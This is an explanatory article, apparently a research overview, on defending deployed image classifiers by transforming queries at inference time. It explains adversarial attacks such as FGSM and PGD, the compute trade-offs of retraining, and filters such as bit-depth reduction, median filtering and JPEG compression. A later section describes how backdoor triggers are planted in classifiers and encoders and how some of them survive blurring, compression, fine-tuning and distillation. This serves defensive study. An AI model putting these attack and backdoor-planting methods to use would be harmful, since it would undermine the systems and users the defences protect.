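# Defending a Deployed Model by Transforming Its Inputs at Query Time

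## What does it mean to defend a model when a query arrives?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Its developers train it on labelled examples, then deploy it to answer queries from people its owner may know nothing about. Some of those people want a wrong answer, such as a fraudster facing an automated identity check or the maker of a phishing page that a filter is about to inspect. A query-time defence acts only when a query arrives. The owner leaves the training data and the model's weights (the numbers set by training) unchanged, and alters each input before the model processes it, for instance by compressing a photograph or adding a little random noise. Researchers also call this a test-time, test-phase or inference-time defence.

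### A small change that flips the answer

Call the trained classifier f and the query x. If x is an image, it is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel. For every class f returns a score, and the class with the highest score is the answer. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and on purpose so that f gets it wrong. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, write the condition down exactly. Given an image x with true label y, the attacker looks for a change δ such that

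the top-scoring class of f(x + δ) is not y, while ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and every entry of x + δ stays between 0 and 1.

The perturbation budget ε limits the size of δ so that a person can still recognise the altered image. Researchers usually measure that size with the max norm or the ℓ2 norm. The max norm, written ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, the usual max-norm budget is 8/255, which lets each colour value move by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Changing all 3,072 values by that much gives a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 that Croce and colleagues use in one of their tests. A robustness figure for one norm is therefore a poor guide to robustness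 under the other.

Real attackers do not have to stay within such a budget. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector. Among 4,600 samples that the detector's image classifier had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made with simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring, without optimisation. Small-ε attacks remain the standard laboratory test because they are exactly defined, and most of the evidence on query-time defences concerns them.

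*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains that a change too small to notice can alter a model's answer because its effects add up across many input values. Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each of 100 input values by a weight of +1 or −1 and summing the results, and answers "yes" when the score is positive. If an input scores 2, an attacker can lower by 0.03 every value whose weight is +1 and raise by 0.03 every value whose weight is −1. Each change lowers the score by 0.03, so together the 100 changes lower it by 3, to −1, and the answer flips.

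In general the score moves by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs, the same 0.03 would move it by 300. The shift is this large because the attacker chooses the direction of each change. In the example above, moving each value up or down by 0.03 at random would typically shift the score by only 0.3, a tenth of what the attacker achieves, because the contributions would mostly cancel. The attack has a Euclidean length of 0.3, and a change of that length to a single input would also move the score by only 0.3.

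Near any given input, a neural network behaves enough like a sum of 100 terms for the trick to work. Instead of the signs of the weights, the attacker uses the signs of the gradient. For each input value, the gradient gives the rate at which the model's loss (its penalty for a wrong answer) rises as that value rises. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues computes the gradient once and moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. They tried it on a simple model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With ε set to 0.25, the error rate rose to 99%.

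Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If the total change exceeds the budget, PGD moves the image back to the nearest permitted point, which is the projection in the name. ("Descent" is a slight misnomer when the attacker wants any wrong answer, because the attack then increases the loss.) *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) presents PGD as the "ultimate" first-order adversary, meaning the strongest attack that uses gradients alone, on the grounds that the peaks of the loss around an image have a surprisingly tractable structure. PGD can still miss adversarial examples, so its failure to find one within the budget doesn't prove that none exists.

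### Where a defender can act

A defender has three things to work on: the training data, the weights and the query. Work on the training data includes removing samples that an attacker has planted there. Work on the weights mostly means adversarial training, in which the developer keeps generating adversarial examples during training and teaches the model their correct labels, at considerable expense. That leaves the query. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*, use a finer scale of five stages, from pre-training to inference, and at the inference stage, on their account, the defender controls only the input samples. They write the defended model as a composition, which with a small t for the transformation is

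f(t(x)).

The user sends x, the defender computes t(x), and the model answers t(x) instead of x. If t is a fixed filter, the defender doesn't need access to the model's internals. In *Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing for Fast Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024) therefore describe test-time defences as a natural fit for services that run on somebody else's model and for old models that nobody will retrain.

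A good t has to meet two conflicting requirements. On an ordinary query, f(t(x)) should equal f(x), a property called invariance. On an attacked query, f(t(x + δ)) should equal the true label y, so the transformation has to change the model's answer. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model*, call this family "Input-Change Defenses" and single out the difficulty of doing both. In the toy model, rounding every value to one decimal place would meet both requirements by removing the 0.03 perturbation, provided the honest inputs were already round numbers, but photographs generally don't meet that condition.

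Wu and colleagues sort the possible transformations by how the defender obtains them. Some are standard image operations that need no training, such as cropping and rescaling, compressing to JPEG, or reducing the number of colour levels. Others are networks trained beforehand to rebuild a clean image from a damaged one, which is usually called purification when the network is a generative model. The rest use optimisation to compute a separate correction γ for each query and feed the model x + γ. All of these fit the form f(t(x)).

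The transformation t can also be random. The defender may then run the model on several random versions of a query and return the most common answer, a majority vote. Drawing a new t for every query can be compared to moving-target defence, the security practice of continually changing a system so that an attacker's knowledge of it becomes outdated.

### Refusing, blurring the answer, adapting the model

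Transforming the input is one of several things an owner can do when a query arrives, and the literature often shelves them together.

The owner can use a detector to inspect x and refuse to answer if it looks adversarial. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) distinguishes detection from both input transformation and adversarial training. It gives the example of a self-driving car, which has to know which road sign it is looking at and can't learn this from a refusal. But transformations can also be used for detection. Some of the detectors that Wu and colleagues survey compare the model's answers before and after a transformation and treat disagreement as a sign of attack. Such a defence computes f(t(x)) but need not return it to the user as the answer. The owner can also ban an account whose queries are too similar to one another, since an attacker who is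 refining an image sends many near-copies of it.

A different approach leaves the input x unchanged and modifies the output f(x) before returning it. The defender distorts the confidence scores to mislead an attacker who uses them to guide the attack, while keeping the top class the same. Wu and colleagues call this giving inexact feedback, and they include small random noise on the input in the same category because its purpose is also to mislead. But this noise changes the input, so it makes more sense to treat it as an input transformation.

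The last alternative is to adapt the model itself while it is answering. The taxonomy of Croce and colleagues is the clearest guide here, though it covers only defences that run an iterative optimisation at test time. They contrast these with static defences, which keep the input and the weights fixed at inference, and divide the optimisation-based defences by what they change. *Input purification* changes the input and has the unchanged model classify the result, while *model adaptation* changes the model's weights, internal state or activations.

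Of the nine defences the researchers examined, seven purify the input and two adapt the model. One purifier shifts the image in whatever direction makes the classifier more confident in its initial prediction. One of the model-adapting defences adds offsets to each layer's output and recomputes them for every query. Only purification has the form f(t(x)). Plain JPEG compression falls outside the scheme because it optimises nothing, and the researchers explicitly exclude pure randomisation.

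They call all nine "adaptive" because the computation adapts to the input. The word has an unrelated meaning in "adaptive attack", which is an attack whose designer knows about the defence in place. A reader may therefore come across an adaptive attack on an adaptive defence, where the word is used in both senses.

### What the attacker knows, and how to keep score

A white-box attacker can read the model's weights and compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only send queries and see answers. NIST concedes that white-box assumptions are very strong but justifies them as a test against the worst case.

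For a query-time defence, the term "white-box" doesn't settle whether the attacker knows about the transformation t. NIST defines it as full knowledge of the system, including its protections. Croce and colleagues take the same view and give their attacker the weights of the classifier and of any auxiliary model, but not the state of the random number generator. Wang and colleagues instead use "white-box" for an attacker who has the model's architecture and gradients but is unaware of the defence, and "adaptive" for one who knows about it. The difference matters because an attacker who follows the gradient of f while the service runs f(t(x)) is optimising against the wrong function, and the defence may survive because of that mismatch.

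A black-box attacker learns more from each query if the service returns scores rather than only the winning class. In the toy model, an attacker who sees scores can query the original input once, then nudge each of the 100 values in turn and query again, learning the sign of every weight in 101 queries. An attacker who sees only labels has to search for the boundary between classes by trial and error. Even so, NIST reports that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

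A transferred attack may need no queries. The attacker runs a white-box attack on a substitute model and sends the result to the target. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this between two digit classifiers, one ordinary and one adversarially trained. The adversarially trained model had an error rate of 19.6% on examples made on the ordinary model, and the ordinary model had an error rate of 40.9% on examples made on the adversarially trained one. Yang and colleagues say that no solid theory explains why such attacks transfer. Against a query-time defence, the most convenient substitute is f itself, without the transformation t.

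The outcome is summarised by benign accuracy, the share of unattacked inputs that the model answers correctly, and robust accuracy, the share it answers correctly under a stated attack. Robust accuracy depends on which attack is used. Croce and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier, already hardened in training, whose benign accuracy was 88.0%. At a max-norm budget of 8/255, its accuracy fell to 66.6% under an attack that used only the model's output labels and made 10,000 queries, and to 63.7% under a gradient attack. A better search can only lower the figure, so any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value.

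Reported robust accuracy also depends on the denominator. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and 400 of those are still classified correctly under attack. Its robust accuracy is 40%, but a paper that counts only the 900 images classified correctly before the attack would report 44%.

### "Input Restoration"

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and measures against them, lists the idea for security practitioners as "Predictive AI Input Restoration" in its 2026.07 version. The entry recommends preprocessing inputs at inference "to remove, reduce, or disrupt adversarial perturbations" before they reach the model. It lists denoising, compression, reconstruction, resampling, feature squeezing (which strips out fine detail) and randomised transformations. "Restoration" describes only some of these methods, because a denoiser tries to recover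 the image as it was before the attack, whereas a random resize only tries to disrupt the perturbation.

MITRE has separate entries for related approaches, including "Sanitize Training Data", "Predictive AI Model Hardening" (which covers adversarial training), "Predictive AI Adversarial Input Detection" and "Predictive AI Output Obfuscation". It also assigns each measure to phases of a system's life. Model Hardening belongs to data preparation and model engineering. Input Restoration skips model engineering and extends through deployment into maintenance, which fits a defence that leaves the weights unchanged. The words "Predictive AI" limit Input Restoration to classifiers and similar models; generative models have a separate entry on guardrails, which can block or modify a prompt. MITRE advises evaluating any restoration step against adaptive adversaries who take the preprocessing into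 account.

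## Which retraining costs does this avoid, and which costs replace them?

Adversarial training does all its extra computation before deployment. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) points out that once the hardened model is in service, each prediction takes the same amount of computation as before. A query-time defence avoids the extra training but adds work to every query, including the great majority that nobody has tampered with. Wang and colleagues likewise note that training-time defences require the owner to replace the current model, while test-time defences increase the computation for each query. Which approach uses less computation overall depends mainly on how many queries the model receives.

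### Why adversarial training is expensive

In ordinary training, the developer runs a batch of examples through the model (a forward pass), works back through the network to find how the loss changes with each weight (a backward pass), and adjusts the weights. Adversarial training inserts an attack before each adjustment. Its objective is

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

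where θ stands for the weights and the average runs over the training examples. In words, the developer wants weights that keep the loss low even under the worst permitted change δ.

No formula gives the inner maximum, so the developer approximates it with several steps of PGD, each of which needs its own forward and backward pass to find the gradient for the pixels. The weights then change, so the next batch needs a new attack. The steps can't run in parallel because each one starts from the perturbation that the previous one produced, as Johnson and Rim (2026) note in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*. The rule of thumb in *Fast is better than free* (2020) is that N attack steps make training about N times slower. Ten steps is a common choice, and *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) uses it for its standard baselines.

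Measured slowdowns are smaller than the rule suggests. Johnson and Rim timed training on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using a single graphics card. One epoch (a full pass through the training set) took about 5.4 seconds for ordinary training, plus 2.65 seconds for each attack step. Ten steps brought the epoch to 32 seconds, and forty steps, the conventional number for MNIST, brought it to 110 seconds, about twenty times the ordinary figure. *Ignition Phase* (2025) reports 19 seconds for an ordinary epoch of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and 124 seconds with a 20-step attack. At that rate, 100 epochs take nearly three and a half hours instead of half an hour. One attack step therefore took about half as long as an ordinary weight update on MNIST and about a quarter as long with ResNet-50, partly because an attack step needs gradients only for the pixels, not the weights.

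Training with fewer attack steps saves time but can reduce robustness. In *TAET* (2025), which concerns datasets where some classes have far fewer examples than others, an epoch took 54 seconds with five attack steps, 85 with ten and 270 with forty. Accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, was 19.8% after training with five steps and 31.2% with ten.

Retraining for a few hours on one graphics card is a small burden, but the burden becomes serious with large models such as CLIP, OpenAI's system for matching images to captions, which many vision-language models use to process images. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) report in *Double Visual Defense* that adversarial training often adds five to ten times more compute to a training run that already needs a lot. They trained a robust CLIP from scratch on about 5.8 billion samples, which took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large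 cluster of Google's AI chips. It took that long even though they saved compute by using attacks of only two to four steps and, for nearly nine-tenths of the samples, small images 112 pixels on a side.

More compute alone won't solve the problem. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) fitted scaling laws to 238 training runs on CIFAR-10 and predicted that current methods would need to run for thousands of years on a leading supercomputer to match human robustness.

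### Cheaper ways to harden a model

The best-known way to speed up adversarial training is the "free" method from Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*. One backward pass can compute the gradients for both the weights and the pixels, so their method updates the model and the attack at the same time. It then replays the same batch so that the attack can build up over several rounds. The developer runs correspondingly fewer epochs; *SORA* (2026) describes a setting with eight replays and ten epochs. Shafahi and colleagues reported training 7 to 30 times faster than other strong methods. In two days on four graphics cards, they trained a classifier that kept 40% accuracy under PGD on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

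Developers can also reduce computation by using only one attack step, but this can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which the model learns to resist the one-step attack and loses its resistance to stronger ones. *SORA* lists this as a known defect of training with the fast gradient sign method. Another option is to attack fewer examples. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) attacks only the most informative fraction of each batch, which cuts the computation for attacks roughly in proportion, with comparable robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Ignition Phase* uses ordinary training for the first 10 to 30 of 100 epochs and saves 8% to 25% of the training time.

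Johnson and Rim train without attack steps, instead penalising the model for responding strongly along a few sensitive directions, which they can identify during the forward pass. An epoch takes as much computation as one with 2.8 attack steps. On MNIST, the resulting model does as well as one trained with 40 attack steps when the changes to the image are very small. When the length of the change is 15% of the image's, its accuracy is 60%, compared with 76% for the 40-step model.

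An owner can also fine-tune an existing model on adversarial examples, which *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) calls the cost-effective route. All the experiments in *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) ran on one A100, a data-centre graphics card. In *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), adversarial fine-tuning took ten hours on one A100 for a smaller CLIP model and six days on four A100s for a larger one. But fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can make the model less accurate on other data. *Double Visual Defense* compares two versions of CLIP that other researchers had adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually hard photographs, these versions scored 20% and 24% without any attack, while the original model scored 71%.

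For a small classifier whose owner holds the weights and the data, then, compute is a weak argument against retraining.

### Data, staff and testing

The owner of a deployed model may not have the data needed to retrain it. OpenAI trained CLIP on a private collection of 400 million image-caption pairs, so nobody outside OpenAI can repeat that training with attacks added. *Double Visual Defense* used a public collection instead and mixed in machine-written captions. Preparing data can take nearly as much compute as training. Generating the captions for *Quality Text, Robust Vision* took 480 GPU-hours (ten days on two A100s), compared with 576 GPU-hours for training the larger model. A smaller captioning model cut the captioning time to three or four days.

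Many owners also lack the staff. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) cites a sample of 28 companies, only six of which were ready to assign staff to building robust models. It also puts the computation needed for robust training at 100 to more than 1,000 times that of ordinary training, far above the six- to twentyfold slowdowns in the recent timings. Its stronger point is that a company that retrains every quarter needs the extra computation each time.

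A new model has to be tested again, and a thorough robustness evaluation often runs 1,000 or more attack iterations per image, an amount of computation that *Stop Walking in Circles!* calls exorbitant. At three forward passes per iteration, running 1,000 iterations on each of 50,000 test images would take 150 million passes. The owner then has to deploy the new model and check every system that depends on the old one's scores. A query-time defence avoids replacing the model but still needs testing, and a random defence needs more testing because its answers vary from run to run.

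A model trained to resist one kind of attack may also be too weak against another, and the owner then has to retrain it. Johnson and Rim trained their models against changes limited in ℓ2 length, then attacked them with changes limited in max norm. The 40-step model kept 89% accuracy at a max-norm budget of 0.1 and 48% at 0.15. They report no useful accuracy at 0.3, the conventional budget for MNIST. Much of the drop reflects the greater total length of the max-norm attacks, but an owner who needs protection at 0.3 would still have to retrain. With a query-time defence, the owner can change the transformation without retraining the model, though the new transformation may work no better.

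### The break-even point

Take a classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images for 90 epochs, the schedule that Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, use for their ImageNet classifiers. Suppose adversarial training adds ten attack steps to every update, and that each step costs as much as three forward passes, one for the forward pass itself and two for the backward pass. The extra work is

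1.28 million × 90 × 10 × 3 ≈ 3.5 billion forward passes.

A majority vote over ten versions of each query adds nine model passes per query. At a million queries a day, those passes use more compute than the retraining after a little over a year, or about 384 million queries. A purifier whose work equals 100 passes per query reaches that point after five weeks, or about 35 million queries. A single fixed filter followed by one run of the model adds no passes, so by this measure it never reaches that point.

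The result depends on how the developer trains the model. The table shows the same calculation for lighter forms of adversarial training, with the same assumptions about compute per pass. The last row includes all the compute used for fine-tuning, because the owner already has a trained model.

| Training | Added forward passes | Ten votes cost more after | A 100-pass purifier costs more after |
|---|---|---|---|
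| 10 attack steps, 90 epochs | 3.5 billion | 384 million queries | 35 million queries |
| 3 attack steps, 90 epochs | 1.0 billion | 115 million queries | 10 million queries |
| 1 attack step, 90 epochs | 346 million | 38 million queries | 3.5 million queries |
| 10 attack steps, 10 epochs of fine-tuning | 422 million | 47 million queries | 4.2 million queries |

The defences in these rows don't provide equal robustness. The calculation also assumes that a pass takes the same compute in training as in service, that the transformation takes none, and that the first training run succeeds. Failed runs and repeated retraining favour the query-time defence. With four retrainings a year, the ten-vote defence uses less compute up to about 1.5 billion queries a year. The timings above favour retraining. If an attack step takes between a quarter and a half as long as an ordinary update, the first break-even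 point falls to between 100 and 190 million queries. "Free" training would bring it close to zero.

Compute is also only part of the comparison, because a defence that makes the model less accurate creates errors of its own. Raff and colleagues work out how much accuracy is worth giving up. Let A be the accuracy of the undefended model, p the share of queries that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost to the defence. Assume that every attack on the undefended model succeeds and that the defended model is as accurate on attacked queries as on ordinary ones. The undefended model then errs at a rate of (1 − p)(1 − A) + p, and the defended one at 1 − A + z. If all errors cost the same, the two are equal when

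z = pA.

With 95% accuracy and one attack in every hundred queries, the defence is worth having only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points. This limit comes from work on robust training, but the same algebra holds for a defence that acts on the query. According to the same work, a larger loss of accuracy can be worth accepting if errors under attack do far more harm than ordinary ones. For example, a lender may recover money from an honest borrower whom a model approved by mistake, while a fraudster has already moved it abroad.

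### Models that nobody can retrain

A company that uses a model through somebody else's API can't change the weights, but it can still transform each image before sending it. If the provider charges per call, a majority vote would multiply the company's bill by ten. The defence would also protect only the company's own traffic.

An app maker who has only a compiled, inference-only model can't fine-tune it. Mobile frameworks such as TensorFlow Lite can compile models into this form, which lacks back-propagation, the procedure behind the backward pass (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026, *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*). The original developer can still retrain the source model and ship an update. Compilation also hinders attackers, who have to reconstruct the model from optimised binary code before they can use its gradients.

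About a third of the 17 attack papers in that review concern adversarial attacks, but none of its 44 defence papers addresses them. Query-time defences could fill this gap, but those that need a lot of computation are poorly suited to phones because, as Tsiatsikas and colleagues note, such devices have limited resources for validating inputs. Running the model ten times per photograph would also drain the battery, so a single filter that needs little computation is more plausible.

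### Hidden triggers

A third-party model may also contain a backdoor, or trojan. An attacker plants one by tampering with the training data or the weights so that the model behaves normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. The model then gives the answer the attacker chose. An owner who suspects this may have neither the original training data nor access to the weights.

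*TrojanDec* (Liu, Wang and Jia, 2025) presents a defence designed for that position. The model is an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called features, and customers build their own classifiers on those features. The defender can send images to the encoder and read the features it returns, but has no clean reference images.

TrojanDec covers part of the query image with a square of random pixels and sends the result to the encoder. It repeats this with the square in many positions and measures how similar each set of features is to that of the uncovered image. On a clean image, the square's position makes little difference, so the similarity scores form a single cluster. On an image with a trigger, any square that hides enough of the trigger changes the features sharply. In the example plotted in the paper, most scores from these squares fall below 0.7, while most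 of the others stay above 0.9. TrojanDec then uses a statistical test to check whether one cluster or two fits the scores better, and flags the image as suspect if two fit better.

For a suspect image, TrojanDec selects the masked copy whose features differ most from the original's, because the square mask in that copy most probably covers the whole trigger. A diffusion model, a kind of image generator, then repaints the masked area. With encoders trained on CIFAR-10, the repainted images gave higher accuracy than the masked images alone, rising from 66% to 73% on one task and from 38% to 60% on another.

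An attack that planted triggers in CLIP was tested on three image-recognition tasks. It succeeded on at least 97% of triggered images without the defence and on at most 4% with it. The defence lowered accuracy on clean images by less than one percentage point. It was less effective when the attacker put the trigger in a random place in each image. On satellite photographs, that attack still succeeded 21% of the time, whereas an untampered encoder put only 3.5% of triggered images in the attacker's class.

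With the default settings for 32-by-32-pixel images, the square has 18 × 18 = 324 positions, so each check needs 324 masked copies. Processing them in batches takes 1.9 milliseconds on an A100, so the user notices less delay than the number of passes suggests, although the owner still pays for the computation. The diffusion model runs only on suspect images.

TrojanDec assumes that the trigger is a patch, and Liu and colleagues leave other kinds to future work. Lee and colleagues built a kind of trigger that is harder to remove. They find a feature that many clean training images already share, then relabel the images that have it (3% or 5% of the training set) without changing their pixels. To activate the trigger later, the attacker gives a new image the same feature, either by pasting a small patch into a corner or by replacing the lowest spatial frequencies, which carry an image's broad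 variations of light and colour.

They then blurred the images or compressed them to JPEG before classification. For comparison, they did the same to a universal adversarial perturbation, a fixed overlay that fools an untampered model on most images. The overlay's success rate fell from 83% to 13% under the strongest blur and to 0.2% under the heaviest compression. Both triggers still worked at least 99% of the time. This is expected for the low-frequency trigger, because blurring and JPEG mostly discard fine detail. A movable mask might find the corner patch, though they didn't test TrojanDec. Such a mask could not cover a change that extends across the whole picture.

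Retraining did not reliably remove the triggers either. Fine-tuning on 1% of the data left the low-frequency trigger working 99.8% of the time in one network. In a smaller network, it cut the rate to 3%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 68% to 55%. Distillation, which trains a new model to imitate the suspect one on clean images, usually removes a conventional trigger, but these triggers survived it, with success rates between 95% and 99% in the main tests.

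### How far "no retraining" holds

A light filter can go in front of a finished model with no further work, but stronger transformations may need more. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) describes BaRT (Barrage of Random Transforms), a defence that picks from a large set of image transformations and applies them in random order. In *Build a Computationally Efficient Strong Defense Against Adversarial Example Attacks*, Liu, DiValentin and colleagues (2024) tried 33 such transformations with models that were already trained. They argue that a company can add them to a hosted service without large architectural changes. But each extra transformation lengthens the run time and makes the picture harder to recognise, so they recommend three well-chosen ones instead of BaRT's five. Their evidence concerns how often a changed answer exposes an attack,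 so it doesn't show how often the model answers correctly.

A classifier trained on ordinary photographs often misreads heavily altered ones, and the usual remedy is to fine-tune it on transformed images. Because this needs no attack steps, ten epochs on ImageNet would take only about 38 million forward passes, roughly 1% of the 3.5 billion above. Fine-tuning requires the weights and suitable training data, which the API customer and the app maker lack. It can also weaken the protection, since a model that has learned to ignore the transformation may give an attacked image the same wrong answer before and after it.

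A purifier avoids retraining the classifier, but someone has to train the purifier. TrojanDec used a diffusion model that other researchers had already trained, and an owner who works with everyday photographs can often do the same. For medical scans or factory images, there may be no suitable pretrained generator, and training one requires a large collection of clean examples. The owner can then use that generator for several classifiers that receive the same kind of image. Defences that keep regenerating a pool of models do not avoid retraining, because it is part of their design.

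## How can changing an input undo an attack?

An attacker tunes a perturbation to one model and one exact arrangement of pixels, but the right answer depends on much coarser content. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after someone shifts it by a pixel, blurs it a little or saves it with fewer colours. An input transformation disturbs the picture enough to spoil the perturbation but too little to hide the cat. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2019) start from the same contrast in *Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks*, noting that shifts and rotations can disrupt both networks and the attacks on them, while human vision copes with such changes.

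In the toy model with 100 inputs, shifting the whole attacked input by one place means that each change is multiplied by its neighbour's weight instead of its own. If the signs of neighbouring weights are unrelated, about half the changes now raise the score, and the total effect typically falls from 3 to 0.3. The shift would also scramble the toy model's score on an unattacked input, so this defence needs a classifier that tolerates small shifts. Networks trained on randomly cropped photographs mostly tolerate them.

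### How fragile is a perturbation?

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, tested whether resizing an attacked image could undo the attack. They took 500 ImageNet photographs that the classifier Inception-v3 got right and ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. Inception-v3 classified 2.6% of the attacked photographs correctly at 330 by 330 pixels and 97.8% when enlarged to 331 by 331.

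Enlarging an image blends neighbouring pixels, so part of that recovery may come from blurring. A second test avoided this by shifting the image instead. The researchers placed each 330-pixel image in a corner of a 331-pixel frame and computed an attack that worked in three of the four corners. Accuracy was 0.8% in those three corners and 70.2% in the fourth, although the image had moved by only a pixel.

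The single-step fast gradient sign method was much harder to undo. At a max-norm budget of 10/255, moving the image to the fourth corner raised accuracy only from 34.5% to 38.8%. Xie and colleagues explain that attacks with many steps overfit to the model they target. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) adds that the Carlini–Wagner attack is easy to undo because it changes the image as little as possible, leaving it barely on the wrong side of the boundary between classes. Only some attacks are this fragile, so an attacker can avoid much of the problem by accepting a larger or less specialised perturbation.

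### Fixed filters

The simplest filter reduces the number of colour levels. An ordinary image file stores each colour value in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, reduce this to i bits by computing

t(x) = round(x × (2^i − 1)) / (2^i − 1).

With i = 3 there are 8 levels, spaced 1/7 apart. Suppose an attack adds 0.03 to a pixel, about the usual budget of 8/255. A pixel at 0.52 moves to 0.55. The filter multiplies these values by 7, giving 3.64 and 3.85, and rounds both to 4. It then divides by 7 and returns 0.571 in both cases, so the change vanishes. But if the pixel was at 0.49, the attack moves it to 0.52. Those values round to 3 and 4, so the filter returns 0.429 and 0.571, and the change grows from 0.03 to 0.143, almost fivefold. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) warns more generally that a badly built filter may enlarge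 the perturbation.

If pixel values are spread evenly, a change of 0.03 crosses a rounding boundary in 0.03 × 7 = 21% of pixels. Rounding enlarges the change to 0.143 in those pixels and removes it from the rest, so the average change is still 0.03. On average, the attack would affect a model that simply adds up small effects as much as before.

Rounding works better when pixel values are far from a rounding boundary. In MNIST's handwritten digits, most pixels are nearly black or nearly white, and 1-bit rounding has a single boundary at 0.5. A change of 0.3 can't push a pixel across it from below 0.2 or above 0.8. Pixel values in photographs don't cluster away from the boundaries, and rounding seems to help there mainly by disturbing the input in a way the attacker didn't plan for. On CIFAR-10, 4-bit rounding raised accuracy from 0% to 84% under one version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, but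 only from 15% to 21% under the fast gradient sign method.

A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of a small window around it. If eight pixels in a 3-by-3 window lie between 0.48 and 0.53 and an attacker sets the ninth to 1, the average rises noticeably, but the median stays near 0.5. The filter therefore works well against attacks that change a few pixels a lot. Rounding does little to undo such attacks. Non-local means, a related filter, averages similar patches from a wider area of the image.

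Xu and colleagues tested these filters without retraining the models. The attacker had the model's weights but did not know about the filter. Each cell gives accuracy on benign inputs, then average accuracy across nine to eleven attacks.

| Filter | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% / 13.0% | 94.8% / 2.3% | 69.7% / 2.8% |
| Rounding (1 bit on MNIST, otherwise 4) | 99.3% / 62.7% | 93.1% / 44.8% | 68.0% / 52.1% |
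| Median, 2-by-2 window | 99.3% / 48.1% | 89.3% / 77.3% | 65.4% / 68.1% |
| Non-local means | not tested | 91.2% / 53.0% | 65.4% / 57.1% |

On ImageNet, the median filter appears to do better under attack than without one because the two figures come from different sets of images. The attacked figures use 100 images per dataset that the model had classified correctly before the attack, while the benign figures include images it gets wrong even without an attack. The averages also hide weak results, such as the ImageNet model with the median filter scoring only 22% under the fast gradient sign method.

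Xu and colleagues advise against using any of these filters alone. An attacker who knows about 1-bit rounding can submit an image that looks uniformly grey, with every pixel at 0.49 or 0.51, and the filter will turn it into any black-and-white picture they like. Xu and colleagues prefer to use the filters to detect attacks, by comparing the model's answers before and after filtering. Against attackers unaware of the defence, this comparison caught 98% of successful attacks on MNIST and about 85% on the other two datasets, with roughly 5% false alarms.

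JPEG compression also rounds. It cuts the image into 8-by-8-pixel blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine waves, and rounds the strength of each wave rather than the value of each pixel, using larger steps for the fine waves. This tends to remove perturbations made of fine detail and leave those made of broad patterns. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier test in which even very heavy compression, at quality 10 out of 100, undid at most 30% of successful fast gradient sign attacks with a budget of 16/255.

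Total-variation minimisation rebuilds the image from a sample of its pixels. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, keep each pixel with a probability of one half and then look for the image z that minimises

(distance between z and x at the kept pixels) + λ × (total variation of z),

where the total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Suppose a row of eight pixels should all be 0.5, but an attack makes them alternate between 0.47 and 0.53. The seven differences of 0.06 add up to 0.42, and flattening the row removes all of it while moving each pixel by only 0.03. A genuine edge from 0.2 to 0.8 adds 0.6 whether it is sharp or gradual, so the method has no reason to blur it. Because the sample of pixels is random, this filter is only partly fixed. Guo and colleagues also tried image quilting, which rebuilds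 the picture from a million small patches cut from clean photographs.

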